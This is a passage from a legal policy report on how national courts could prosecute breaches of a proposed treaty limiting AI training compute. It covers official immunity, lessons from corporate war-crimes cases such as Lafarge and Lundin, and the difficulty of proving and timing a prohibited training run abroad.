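In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an Afghan officer who mistreated prisoners had no functional immunity for war crimes. The Act on the Further Development of International Criminal Law, dated July 30, 2024, put such an exception into statute, confirming that functional immunity does not block prosecutions under Germany's code of international crimes. The act does not affect personal immunity. Functional immunity could still block prosecution of an AI development crime unless the German parliament added the crime to that code or passed a separate exception for it.

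The International Law Commission has spent almost twenty years trying to settle which international crimes functional immunity does not cover. It adopted its latest text on May 15, 2026 (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). Article 6, Article 7 in earlier drafts, lists nine such crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes, apartheid, torture, enforced disappearance, aggression, slavery and the slave trade.

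AI development is not among them, and it would not meet the drafters' tests. Oyarzábal (2025), as chair of the Commission's drafting committee, described those tests in *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction*. International law must clearly recognise and precisely define the crime, and must hold individuals directly responsible for it rather than merely oblige states to suppress it through their own criminal law. An ordinary AI treaty on the hijacking model would do only the latter.

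The committee left out terrorism, despite the many treaties on it, because its definition is disputed. Members also mentioned drug trafficking and corruption, mainly as examples of crimes without enough agreement. A new AI training offence would be in a weaker position than any of these. The list is not meant to be final, but a judge who added AI development to it would be making law rather than applying it.

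Even the nine exceptions are contested. *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission* (2026), by Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, reports that the Commission voted 23 to 4 for the article containing them on April 28, 2026, with 3 abstentions. The three writers assisted the Commission's Russian member, Evgeny Zagaynov, who objected to the article. By his count, only 8 of the 54 national delegations that discussed it called it existing customary law, while 15 said it was not. The Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026) lists the United States, Russia, Japan and Israel among the states that deny that customary law contains such exceptions or is developing them. It adds that in many of the supporting cases nobody had claimed immunity, so the courts never had to reject it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026)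 also finds the state practice too thin to support the exceptions.

These objections matter less between states that have agreed on their own rule. The draft treaty clauses proposed earlier could therefore gain a fourth:

> 4. In proceedings for this offence before the courts of a Party, no official or former official of another Party may rely on functional immunity.

The clause does not affect personal immunity, because a treaty that exposed sitting presidents to arrest would probably lose the support of the governments it most needs. The clause also cannot bind states that are not party to the treaty, so their officials would keep any immunity they have under customary international law.

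### Three defendants

Suppose a company in a non-party state works with a government laboratory to train a model far above the limit. Germany and France have joined the treaty, and both have made the offence punishable whenever a suspect is present. Prosecutors want the company's chief executive, one of its engineers and the minister who directs the laboratory.

The chief executive never leaves her home country. German prosecutors could open a file and perhaps obtain a warrant, as they did for Hassan, but they could also drop the case because she is unlikely to come to Germany. No German court could try her in absentia. France could not open a case, because she has never been there and the case has no French victim. Her own government would refuse extradition for conduct it considers lawful. As a private citizen she has no immunity, but she does not need it while she stays home. Under the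 treaty, she cannot safely visit the party states unless she comes as a member of an official delegation and the host agrees to treat it as a special mission.

The engineer changes planes in Frankfurt. The transit area is German territory, so he is present in Germany even if he never passes border control. The police have to act before his connection leaves, so prosecutors must have identified him and prepared a warrant in advance. Once he is in custody, the prosecute-or-extradite duty applies, and his lawyers would raise the unsettled objection about people from non-party states.

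His government might also claim that he is one of its officials. The Commission's definition covers anyone who represents the state or exercises state functions. *Immunity of State officials from foreign criminal jurisdiction* (Fife, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed whether this definition was too broad but kept it. A company employee would normally fall outside it, but an engineer seconded to the state laboratory would have a reasonable argument for being covered. Under the Commission's text, Germany would have to tell the home state immediately that it was holding one of its officials, and a German court would have to decide on immunity before a trial.

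If the engineer's state claimed immunity for him, it might also be taking responsibility for what he did. The International Court of Justice said this in the Djibouti case, though the International Law Commission declined to put it in its articles. A government that had openly backed the training run would hardly mind taking responsibility. If the claim failed, the engineer, who had the least say over the project, would be the only one of the three in court.

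The minister comes to Frankfurt on a private trip. He is not a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, so in the Commission's view he has no personal immunity. He has functional immunity because directing a state laboratory is an official act, and he would keep it after leaving office. The offence is not among the nine exceptions to this immunity, and the fourth clause does not apply because his state never joined the treaty, so German police should let him go. If his state had joined, the clause would remove his functional immunity and he could stand trial, unless he had come on an official mission or had since become prime minister.

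Germany could try to get round this by adding the offence to its code of international crimes, so that the 2024 reform covered it. But the German constitution ranks the general rules of international law above ordinary statutes, so the judges might have to ask the Federal Constitutional Court whether customary international law still protected him. If they went ahead with the trial, his government could accuse Germany, probably correctly, of the kind of violation that Belgium committed in 2000.

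## Prosecuting companies, executives and engineers

Private companies train most of the leading AI models, so a court enforcing an AI treaty would often have to deal with a company as well as its staff. Prosecutors can start with a company's bank accounts, without waiting for a suspect to travel through their country. But national courts have tried very few businesses over crimes abroad, and the best-known cases have been slow.

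### The Dutch trader who supplied Iraq

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is the main ingredient of mustard gas, which Iraqi forces used against Iranians and Iraq's own Kurds. The textile industry also uses it, and van Anraat said he thought the shipments were for that industry.

Italian police arrested van Anraat in Milan in 1989 at the request of the United States. After an Italian court released him, he fled to Iraq and lived there until the American invasion of 2003. He then returned to the Netherlands, where police arrested him in December 2004. A year later a court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court reduced it by six months because the proceedings had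 lasted too long.

The Netherlands could prosecute van Anraat without universal jurisdiction because he was Dutch. Establishing what he knew was harder. The courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors could not prove he knew that Iraq's leaders intended to commit genocide.

The Harvard Sussex draft would have made conduct close to Van Anraat's trade a crime in itself. Dutch prosecutors instead had to charge him with helping in particular attacks, and that charge would have failed if Iraq had stored the gas and never used it.

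### Lafarge's payments in Syria

The French cement company Lafarge bought an unfinished plant in north-east Syria in 2007 and opened it in 2010, shortly before the civil war. Other French companies left the country in 2012, but Lafarge evacuated only its foreign staff and kept its Syrian employees at work. It paid three armed groups, including Islamic State, to let trucks and workers through. On April 13, 2026, a Paris court convicted the company of financing terrorism. Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the judges put the payments at nearly 5.6 million euros.

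The defendants argued that the groups had extorted the money. The judges replied that Lafarge could have closed the plant and had profited from the arrangement, which kept Turkish competitors out of the region. An AI company might argue that its rivals had forced it to exceed a training limit. A court that followed the Paris judges' reasoning would ask whether the company could have stopped, and it almost always could have.

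Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, received six years in prison, and his deputy Christian Herrault received five. Both went to prison directly from the hearing. Two former executives of the Syrian subsidiary received five years and three years, with two years of the shorter sentence suspended. The intermediaries and security staff who had worked in Syria did not attend the trial. Their sentences ranged from 18 months to seven years, so at least one was longer than Lafont's. Lawyers for Lafont and Herrault said they would appeal.

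Lafarge received the maximum fine for the terrorism offence, only 1.125 million euros. It also shares a 4.57 million euro fine with the four executives for breaking sanctions. The court ordered the company to forfeit another 30 million euros in assets, according to SOFX's *Paris Court Convicts Lafarge of IS Financing, Orders €30M Asset Seizure* (2026). Investigating judges had ordered Lafarge to deposit the same sum as security in 2018, so the court may have kept money that France already held.

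Lafarge is also under separate investigation for complicity in crimes against humanity. In 2019 a Paris appeal court dismissed that charge because the company had paid for business reasons and had not wanted the crimes to happen. The Court of Cassation reversed the decision in 2021. According to TRIAL International's summary, it is enough that a company knowingly paid millions to an organisation it knew was criminal. Five years after that ruling, the charge has not reached trial.

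### The Lundin Oil executives and Sudan

Sweden's case concerns oil exploration in what is now South Sudan. According to ThePrint, prosecutors say that Lundin Oil asked the Sudanese government to secure a possible oilfield, knowing that this meant seizing the area by force. They accuse Ian Lundin, the company's former chairman, and Alex Schneiter, its former chief executive, of complicity in war crimes that the army and allied militias committed against civilians between 1999 and 2003. Both men deny the accusation.

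Lundin is a Swedish citizen, so Sweden could try him under nationality jurisdiction. Schneiter, who is Swiss and lives abroad, argued that Swedish courts had no power over him, but in November 2022 the Swedish Supreme Court ruled that they did. It relied on universal jurisdiction and did not require him to be in Sweden, but it looked for a link between the case and the country, and found one in his work for a Swedish company. In an interview reported in *Lundin Oil Case* (Chang, 2026), the lawyer Santio Daniel similarly cited the gravity of the crimes and a sufficient connection with Sweden.

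The Schneiter ruling would be only partly useful in an AI case. A Canadian who managed a prohibited training run in Asia for a Swedish company would have as strong a connection with Sweden as Schneiter had. But the court was able to accept a weak connection because customary law lets every state try war crimes, and there is no such universal jurisdiction over AI development. An American who works for an American laboratory might have no connection with Sweden.

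The trial opened in September 2023, after more than a decade of investigation and an 80,000-page report, and became the longest in Swedish history, according to AFP's *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs*. Prosecutors made their closing demands after more than 300 days in court (Justice Info's *Prison sentences sought for the two Lundin executives*). They asked for ten years in prison for Lundin and six for Schneiter (Arab News' *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs* (2026)).

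The court has not yet reached a verdict. It postponed its judgment from December 3, 2026, to February 17, 2027, because the judges needed more time to write it, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). In Johansson's *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom* ("The lawyers on the postponed judgment") (2026), Per E Samuelson, one of the defence lawyers, said that anything but a full acquittal was unthinkable.

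Andersen (2026) reports in *Nu kommer nästa miljonnota i Lundinmålet* ("Now comes the next bill of millions in the Lundin case") that the defence has submitted a bill of up to 800 million kronor, roughly 70 million euros, for about ten years' work. Few governments would want to hold many trials on that scale.

### The French sellers of surveillance technology

In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to sell Libya a system for intercepting communications. Human rights groups say that Muammar Gaddafi's security services used it to find opponents, whom they then tortured. The groups filed a complaint in Paris in October 2011. Prosecutors saw too little reason to investigate, but an investigating judge opened a case in 2012, and the appeal court let it continue.

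In 2021 judges charged the company, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit re Libya* records that the appeal court cancelled the charges against the employees in November 2022 and upheld the others. TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026) lists the investigation as completed in 2025, but the London law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) still listed the case as ongoing in May 2026, more than fourteen years after the complaint.

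Amesys later became Nexa Technologies, which allegedly sold Egypt a similar system. FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* cites a French magazine's finding that the company had changed its name and shareholders to make the sale. Judges charged Nexa and four of its staff in 2021. In December 2022 the appeal court dismissed all five charges for lack of evidence but ordered the investigation to continue. Investigators still had to find out whether the Egyptian authorities had used the software to repress opponents.

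Another French company, Qosmos, faced a complaint in 2012 over its part in a planned surveillance system for Syria. It said it had withdrawn before the system was working, and the investigation ended without charges.

### Which cases needed universal jurisdiction

| Defendant | Accusation | Basis of jurisdiction | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frans van Anraat | Complicity in war crimes | Nationality | Final sentence of 16½ years, 2009 |
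| Lafarge and its executives | Financing terrorism | Mainly nationality | Convicted April 2026, appeals announced |
| Ian Lundin | Complicity in war crimes | Nationality | Judgment due February 2027 |
| Alex Schneiter | Complicity in war crimes | Universal jurisdiction, with a link to Sweden | Judgment due February 2027 |
| Amesys and two executives | Complicity in torture | Universal jurisdiction (nationality also available) | Charged, investigation complete |
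| Nexa | Complicity in torture and disappearances | Universal jurisdiction (nationality also available) | Charges dismissed 2022, investigation continued |
| Qosmos | Complicity in torture | Nationality available | Closed without charges |

Only Schneiter's case clearly needed universal jurisdiction. The complaint against Amesys relied on it, and TRIAL International lists the Amesys and Nexa cases under it, but both companies are French, so nationality jurisdiction would probably have been enough. TRIAL lists the Lafarge case under both universal jurisdiction and nationality. Its defendants included a Norwegian and a Syrian-Canadian, but the company and its senior executives were French, and head office had approved the payments, so France could probably have claimed territorial jurisdiction as well.

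A case can fail even when the companies have a connection to the prosecuting state. In 2021 French prosecutors began investigating several clothing groups, including Uniqlo and the owner of Zara, over cotton that Uyghurs had allegedly picked or processed under forced labour in China. Some of the companies were French, and others sold clothes in France. In 2023 the prosecutors argued that French courts lacked jurisdiction. The investigating judges dismissed the case, and the Paris appeal court upheld the dismissal in February 2025.

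### Convicting the company itself

The International Criminal Court can try only people, but some national courts can also try companies. Dutch courts have been able to convict companies since 1976 and French courts since 1994. The United States and Britain also prosecute them. Germany does not, though its authorities can fine a company for crimes committed by its managers.

Sweden also allows criminal charges only against people, so Lundin Oil is not a defendant, but prosecutors have asked the court to fine the company and confiscate its profits from the Sudanese business. Kingsley Napley puts the fine at 252,000 euros and the confiscation at about 117 million euros, while The Index Post puts the confiscation at 2.4 billion kronor, or more than 200 million euros. The lower figure is probably the original claim, since prosecutors increased it in 2023. If the court grants either amount, Sweden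 will take far more from Lundin Oil, which it cannot convict, than France took from Lafarge.

For an AI treaty, the size of the penalty is therefore more important than whether national law calls it criminal. The draft convention on crimes against humanity leaves that choice to each state. Article 6(8) requires states to make companies liable "where appropriate", under criminal, civil or administrative law. An AI treaty could be firmer, with a fifth clause to follow the four proposed earlier:

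> 5. Each Party shall make companies liable for this offence. Penalties shall reflect the company's worldwide revenue and include confiscation of its profits from the model and an order to stop using it.

A fixed maximum like Lafarge's 1.125 million euros would be trivial for a company that spends billions on chips.

The clause should also cover parent companies. The Paris court convicted Lafarge even though it ran the Syrian plant through a local subsidiary, of which it owned 98.7 percent. But another charge, endangering the lives of the Syrian employees, failed in 2024 after a chamber of the Court of Cassation advised that French safety rules did not automatically apply to the subsidiary's workers. An AI developer could easily set up a foreign subsidiary to own its data centre, so the treaty should state that ordering or financing the subsidiary's training run is enough to make the parent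 liable.

### Helping an atrocity and breaking a limit

In all of these cases except the Lafarge financing trial, prosecutors accused businesspeople of helping someone else commit an atrocity. They had to prove the atrocity, the help, and what the defendant knew about both. The Lundin trial is so large mainly because the judges must decide what Sudanese soldiers and militias did in a war more than twenty years ago before they can decide what two oil executives contributed to it. The Nexa charges failed because the connection between the software and the repression was not established.

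An AI developer would be the principal offender rather than an accomplice, so the prosecutor would have much less to prove. The crime would be complete once the training run passed the limit, whatever anyone later did with the model. The Lafarge conviction supports this argument. The German research institute IFHV attributes the conviction to the structure of a French offence that requires only knowledge. Prosecutors did not have to show that Lafarge's money had paid for any particular attack, and they won a conviction while the separate complicity case was still under investigation. The institute rightly warns that other countries cannot simply copy the result, but an AI treaty could give all its members an offence with the same structure.

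Customary international law supported universal jurisdiction over Schneiter, but it would not do so without an atrocity. Judges might also hesitate to jail an executive for years over a breach that had hurt nobody. The presiding judge in the Lafarge trial said the hearing would not have been the same without the Syrian employees, who described snipers, kidnappings and threats of dismissal.

Victims also start cases that governments would rather leave alone. The Amesys investigation exists because French law let private complainants go to an investigating judge over the prosecutors' objection. In *An unprecedented verdict*, Kiefer quotes the Lafarge court's view that the crime would probably have stayed hidden without campaigners and Syrian journalists. Kiefer was writing for Sherpa, one of the groups behind the complaint. An AI case might have no victim to file a complaint. The Lafarge judges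 turned away 190 former employees because financing terrorism harms the public interest and not particular people, and a French court would probably say the same about exceeding a training limit. National laws could fill the gap by letting recognised organisations bring complaints, but governments that fear diplomatic trouble might prefer to keep control.

### Executives or engineers

Many people work on a large training run. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes this as the "problem of many hands", in which programmers, companies, officials and users all contribute, so it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The paper is about AI used to commit atrocities, where the system may also do something that nobody foresaw. Unforeseen behaviour is not an obstacle to prosecuting a breach of a training limit, because the offence does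 not depend on what the model does, but it is still hard to hold any one contributor responsible.

ECCHR's *Newsletter 110* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the Lafarge trial, in which responsibility had been spread across the company. The court looked for who had given approval, and found that Lafont, the chief executive, had approved the principle of doing business with the armed groups and that Herrault had led the negotiations with Islamic State. Someone at an AI company also has to approve the budget and allocate the chips, and that person is a better defendant than an engineer who fixed a piece of code.

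The engineer is the person most likely to travel to Frankfurt, but charges against an engineer might not last. The Amesys case suggests this, because the charges against the executives survived and those against the employees did not. The heavy sentences for Lafarge's security staff point the other way, though those men had negotiated or delivered payments themselves. The closest equivalent would be the engineer who launched the training run and watched its total compute pass the limit.

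### Offices, assets and customers

A court can punish a company without holding its managers if the company has assets or business in the country. American prosecutors have used this power most. In 2022 Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States over some of the same payments and agreed to pay 778 million dollars, far more than the Paris court imposed four years later. BNP Paribas, a French bank, had earlier forfeited nearly 9 billion dollars for breaking American sanctions on Sudan and other countries. French investigators are still examining whether the bank was complicit in the crimes committed in Sudan.

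Neither American case relied on universal jurisdiction. BNP Paribas needed to move dollars, which usually pass through banks in New York, and no large bank can survive without access to dollars. A major AI company similarly needs customers, cloud contracts and investors in many countries.

Smaller economies have some leverage too. In August 2024 a judge of Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X nationwide after it refused to remove accounts and closed its Brazilian office. The court also froze money belonging to Starlink, a satellite company with the same owner. X came back online in October after paying its fines and appointing a Brazilian representative, and the whole dispute took less time than a typical extradition.

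States could strengthen this leverage by changing the offence. Germany could make it a crime to sell or operate a model there if its training broke the treaty limit, instead of punishing a training run in Texas. The offence would then take place on German soil, so Germany would have territorial jurisdiction, and the objection about people from non-party states would largely disappear. The EU's AI Act already applies in a similar way to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the European market, and the European Commission can order the withdrawal of a general-purpose model.

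Forced labour offers the clearest comparison. The French criminal case over Uyghur cotton failed for lack of jurisdiction, but from December 2027 an EU regulation will ban products made with forced labour from the European market, wherever they come from. Officials will be able to remove a shirt from sale in Paris without convicting anybody in China, but they will still have to find out how it was made. A ban on prohibited AI models would likewise depend on getting a foreign company's records.

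However, a company may give up a market, especially if it expects the prohibited model to be worth more than all its European customers. It could also keep that model for internal research, as leading laboratories already do with some of their strongest systems, and sell a permitted one abroad. A court could then threaten sales of the permitted model only if the law covered the company's whole business, not just sales of the prohibited model.

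Companies may also restructure before they are tried. Lundin Oil changed its name several times and sold most of its business in 2022, the year before the trial began, and Lafarge merged with a Swiss competitor before it faced any charges. Judges can still pursue the remaining company, but the people, chips and model weights may have moved to a new one. Seizing assets early helps, as with the 30 million euro deposit in France. Swedish prosecutors have also asked for ten-year business bans for Lundin and Schneiter, according to TRT World's *Two oil executives go on trial in Sweden for 'war crimes'* (2023). A ban still applies when a manager moves to another company, but only in countries that enforce it.

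Universal jurisdiction would add little against a commercial laboratory with offices and customers in treaty states, because ordinary jurisdiction over local business would reach the company sooner and cost it more. Universal jurisdiction would matter more for projects that sell nothing abroad, such as a military laboratory or a company that depends on contracts from its own government. No other basis for jurisdiction could reach the foreign staff of these projects for work done in their own country, but they are also the defendants most likely to claim functional immunity.

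## Proving a prohibited training run abroad, and doing so in time

Suppose German police have arrested the engineer in Frankfurt and the judges have decided they may try him. Prosecutors would then have to prove what happened in a Texas data centre they cannot enter, using mostly his employer's records.

### What the prosecution would have to prove

The offence drafted earlier requires proof that an unauthorised training run took place, that it used more than 10^24 FLOP, that the defendant conducted, ordered or financed it, and that he knew what he was doing. Budgets and emails would often settle the last two points. Training compute is harder to prove because an expert witness would have to calculate it.

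The expert could start from the model. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for every token, or word fragment, of training data. If a model has 20 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 20 percent over the limit.

The expert could also estimate the computation from the chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and MIRI assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach half of their top speed. On that assumption, 10,000 H100s would need about 33 hours to train this model. But if they reached only 30 percent of top speed, they would have performed about 7 × 10^23 operations in that time, under the limit. A good defence lawyer could use that difference to win an acquittal. Evidence about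 the chips alone might be enough to convict a developer who went ten times over the limit, but for a narrow breach prosecutors would need the developer's own logs.

Drafters could avoid much of this argument by also making it a crime to exceed MIRI's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP without approval, since even the smaller estimate is about seventy times that limit.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
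|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Chips used, duration, data processed | Whether someone had altered them |
| Chip sales and customs records | How many chips the developer had | What the chips were doing |
| Power records | When the chips were busy | Whether they were training a model or running one |
| Model files | The number of parameters | Usually, the amount of training data |
| Budgets and emails | Who approved the run and what they knew | Whether it went ahead as planned |
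| Testimony from insiders | Any of these | Whether the witness is shifting blame |

Power records are of limited use for detecting a short training run. With their servers and cooling, 10,000 H100s draw roughly 15 megawatts, while a large AI campus can draw hundreds. A 33-hour run on those chips could easily go unnoticed in the campus's electricity bill.

### Asking the developer's government

Prosecutors normally get evidence from another country through mutual legal assistance. German prosecutors would send a request through their justice ministry to the US Justice Department, which could ask an American court to order the company to hand over its logs.

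France's investigation of Elon Musk's social network X shows how easily such a request can fail. Paris prosecutors searched X's French offices in February 2026 and summoned Musk for questioning on April 20. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing child pornography and creating sexual deepfakes (CP24, 2026). In April the US Justice Department turned down several French requests for help, including efforts to compel interviews with Musk and X executives (Brussels Signal, *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X*, 2026). In a letter first reported by the Wall Street Journal, the department accused France of using criminal law "to regulate a public square" (Reuters, *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X*, 2026).

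France and the United States have had a mutual legal assistance treaty since 2001, and the case concerns a service that people use in France. If the US government refused to help even in that case, it would almost certainly refuse to help convict an American for a training run that was legal in Texas.

Evidence would be no easier to get from China. A 2018 Chinese law forbids anyone in the country to give evidence to a foreign criminal investigation without official approval, so even a cooperative company would need permission to send its logs.

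Prosecutors can still search premises within their own borders, as the French did at X's offices. A 2023 EU regulation also lets them order cloud companies that serve Europe to produce stored data directly, even from servers elsewhere, though a company may object that doing so would break another country's law. These powers would help against a developer that rented its chips from a large cloud company, but not against a military laboratory with its own data centre.

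### The 2023 convention on cooperation

States that prosecute atrocities face a similar problem, since the evidence is usually abroad, and they recently wrote a treaty to address it. Sadowski's *The Ljubljana-The Hague Convention* (2025) recounts that the negotiations took twelve years, during which a plan for mutual legal assistance grew into a much broader agreement. The resulting treaty, the MLA Diplomatic Conference's *Ljubljana-The Hague Convention on International Cooperation in the Investigation and Prosecution* (2023), covers genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Optional annexes add further war crimes, torture, enforced disappearance and aggression, and each annex applies only between states that have both accepted it.

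AI development is not on the list, and adding it would be slow. A state may propose a new annex only once the convention has been in force for five years and fifteen states have ratified it. If the members could not reach consensus, adoption would require a three-quarters majority. The annex would then need three ratifications, and it would bind only the states that accepted it.

The Ljubljana-Hague Convention needs three ratifications to enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Ljubljana* page listed 40 signatories in August 2026, but only Latvia had ratified. Kosovo's parliament voted 83 to 0 for ratification in early December, according to 24 Ore's *Kuvendi ratifikon Konventën e Lubjanës-Hagës* ("Assembly ratifies the Ljubljana-Hague Convention"). Even if a third state ratifies soon, nobody could propose an AI annex before 2032. Neither the United States nor China has signed.

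Negotiators of an AI treaty would do better to copy the convention's rules into their own text. Article 24 covers computer data and business records. Article 34 lets witnesses testify by video. Article 37 may be the most useful, because a witness who travels abroad to give evidence cannot be prosecuted there for anything he did before the trip. An engineer who had worked on the prohibited run could therefore testify in Frankfurt and fly home, provided he left within fifteen days after the authorities told him they no longer needed him.

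Article 30 would be a bigger obstacle, because it allows a state to refuse a request that would harm its "sovereignty, security, ordre public or other essential interests". A government that had backed the training run would rely on it. An AI treaty could remove this ground of refusal for records of training compute, but few governments would agree to that for data centres that also do military work.

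### Whistleblowers

An employee could bypass the government by copying the logs and taking them abroad. Hervé Falciani did something similar when he left HSBC's Swiss private bank with data on thousands of clients. Swiss judges sentenced him in his absence to five years in prison for industrial espionage, but Spain refused to extradite him, and French and Spanish courts accepted the stolen files as evidence. The bank paid 300 million euros in 2017 to settle a French investigation.

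European judges may accept stolen evidence, at least if the authorities had no part in the theft. But a whistleblower who revealed a state-backed AI project could face charges of betraying state secrets, so treaty members would have to offer asylum and probably money.

Prosecutors would also have to show the logs were genuine. Digital records are easy to alter, and an AI system can produce a convincing fake. Prosecutors would therefore want to match the logs against records the whistleblower never controlled, such as electricity meter readings or customs declarations.

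### Inspectors' reports

Inspectors would be better witnesses than a disgruntled employee. Under MIRI's plan, they would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, so they could record a prohibited run as it happened. There is some precedent for passing such records to prosecutors. In 2018, the members of the chemical weapons body, the OPCW, told its staff to share information about chemical attacks in Syria with the UN's evidence-collecting mechanism for that country.

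Governments and companies let inspectors in on the understanding that their secrets will be kept, which can conflict with a defendant's right to see the evidence, including anything that might help the defence. In June 2008 judges at the International Criminal Court halted the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, just before his trial was due to start. Prosecutors had promised confidentiality to obtain more than 200 documents that might help his defence, mostly from the United Nations, and could not show them to his lawyers. The trial began only in January 2009, after the providers relaxed their conditions.

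An AI treaty should therefore specify which records inspectors may give to a court, and require that the defence receive the same records. Prosecutors could present chip counts and running times in open court without revealing how a model works. But governments might well give inspectors less access if they knew that a foreign court could use the findings to imprison their engineers.

### Intelligence that its owner will not disclose

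Inspectors could not enter a non-party state, so the best evidence might come from a rival state's intelligence service. MIRI expects such services to help find hidden chips, alongside supply-chain tracking and monitoring of power use. A satellite image or an intercepted call may be enough to persuade a president, but a court will want to know its source.

Germany has already tried a case in which a foreign government withheld a witness. In February 2003 a Hamburg court sentenced Mounir el-Motassadeq, a Moroccan student, to 15 years in prison for helping the September 11 hijackers. Although the United States wanted him convicted, it would not let Ramzi Binalshibh testify. Binalshibh, a member of the same group, was in US custody, and his testimony might have helped the defence. In March 2004 the Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction because the trial judges had not properly considered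 the effect of the missing testimony. The United States sent summaries of interrogations for the retrial, and Motassadeq received another 15-year sentence in January 2007, nearly four years after the first.

Intelligence is more useful for directing investigators to evidence. Article 17 of the 2023 convention allows one state to pass information to another on condition that it is not used as evidence until the providing state has granted a formal request. The receiving state may still disclose anything that would help clear the accused. If an intelligence service identified the subsidiary that had bought the chips, German police could look for the invoices themselves and never mention the tip in court.

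### How long a run takes and how long a trial takes

An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them would need about two years (6.25 × 10^7 seconds) to reach 10^24 FLOP. That slowness is probably one reason MIRI would leave clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored, since larger clusters would get there much sooner.

| Number of H100s | Approximate price | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
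|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 3 hours |

The prices scale up MIRI's 2025 figure for 16 chips and leave out buildings and power.

The quickest of the Syrian cases took nine years from crime to judgment. An AI case would have fewer facts to establish, but the request for evidence alone could take many times longer than the prohibited training run. A panel appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. In that time, 10,000 H100s could complete roughly 260 runs of 10^24 FLOP, one after another.

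Improvements in algorithms make the delay worse. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for nine years, the same model would take about one twenty-thousandth of the compute, and 16 H100s could train it in under an hour. MIRI's ban on research is meant to stop this trend, but a state outside the agreement could continue the research.

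A conviction would not undo the training. A trained model is a set of files that someone can send abroad in minutes, and a German judge who ordered its deletion could not check for copies in Texas.

### What a court can do before the run starts

The run itself may last a day, but buying the chips and building the data centre usually take many months. Criminal law can act during that period if preparation is itself a crime. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, for example, allows a life sentence for preparing an act of terrorism, even if the attack never happens. An AI treaty could add a sixth clause to the five proposed earlier:

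> 6. A person also commits this offence by knowingly financing, supplying or operating an undeclared cluster of chips, or by agreeing with others to conduct a prohibited training run. A Party with credible evidence of such preparation shall immediately preserve the relevant records and seize any chips on its territory.

Violations of the clause on clusters would be easier to prosecute than conspiracy, because the chips are either in the declared register or not. A conspiracy charge would need evidence of intent, such as a training plan or a witness from the meeting.

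Judges could then issue arrest warrants before training began, but a warrant would not stop work in a country that ignored it. Interpol, which circulates warrants among police forces, is barred from acting in political cases, so it might refuse to circulate these.

Seizure looks more promising than arrest, since it doesn't require a suspect. MIRI points out that a small number of companies make AI chips, so many shipments must pass through a few countries. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in an investigation of smuggling to China. A treaty member could likewise seize chips at its own ports under ordinary territorial jurisdiction.

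None of this would stop a developer who already had 10,000 declared chips doing permitted work. The developer could switch them from answering customers' questions to training a new model, and finish the training the next day. MIRI acknowledges the danger of such a short "breakout time" and relies on verification and the political will to enforce the agreement. Inspectors would need to be able to get the power cut off within hours, much faster than a prosecutor could act.

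### Whether the risk of arrest changes behaviour

A threat of prosecution could still work if it made people refuse to take part in a prohibited training run. The evidence for this is thin, mostly individual stories about travel. In September 2005 Doron Almog, a retired Israeli general, landed at Heathrow, learned that British police had a warrant for his arrest over the destruction of homes in Gaza, and stayed on the plane until it flew back. George W. Bush cancelled a speech in Geneva in 2011 after human rights groups prepared a torture complaint, although the organisers blamed the risk of violent protests.

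These men changed their travel plans, but there is no sign that the warrant or complaint changed any government's policy. Vladimir Putin skipped a 2023 summit in South Africa because of an International Criminal Court warrant, but continued the war in Ukraine.

A company is sometimes easier to pressure. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed in Paris in August 2024. A month later, Telegram announced that it would give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Musk, by contrast, ignored his summons. According to the legal website Lawfare, he probably would not have been arrested even if he had gone, because Durov is a French citizen while Musk is an American whose government supports him. An executive at a leading American AI laboratory would be in Musk's position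 if Washington supported the training run.

Ordinary engineers may be easier to deter than executives. They can find work at another laboratory, and many have families abroad whom they would like to visit. An engineer choosing between two well-paid jobs might turn down the one that would put them at risk of arrest when changing planes in Frankfurt, and a project that needs several hundred specialists could then struggle to hire them.

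A government could respond to foreign arrest warrants by keeping its AI engineers at home, where they would have little reason to worry about them. In early 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they would be detained. Some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly had to hand in their passports.

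## How Belgium and Spain narrowed their laws

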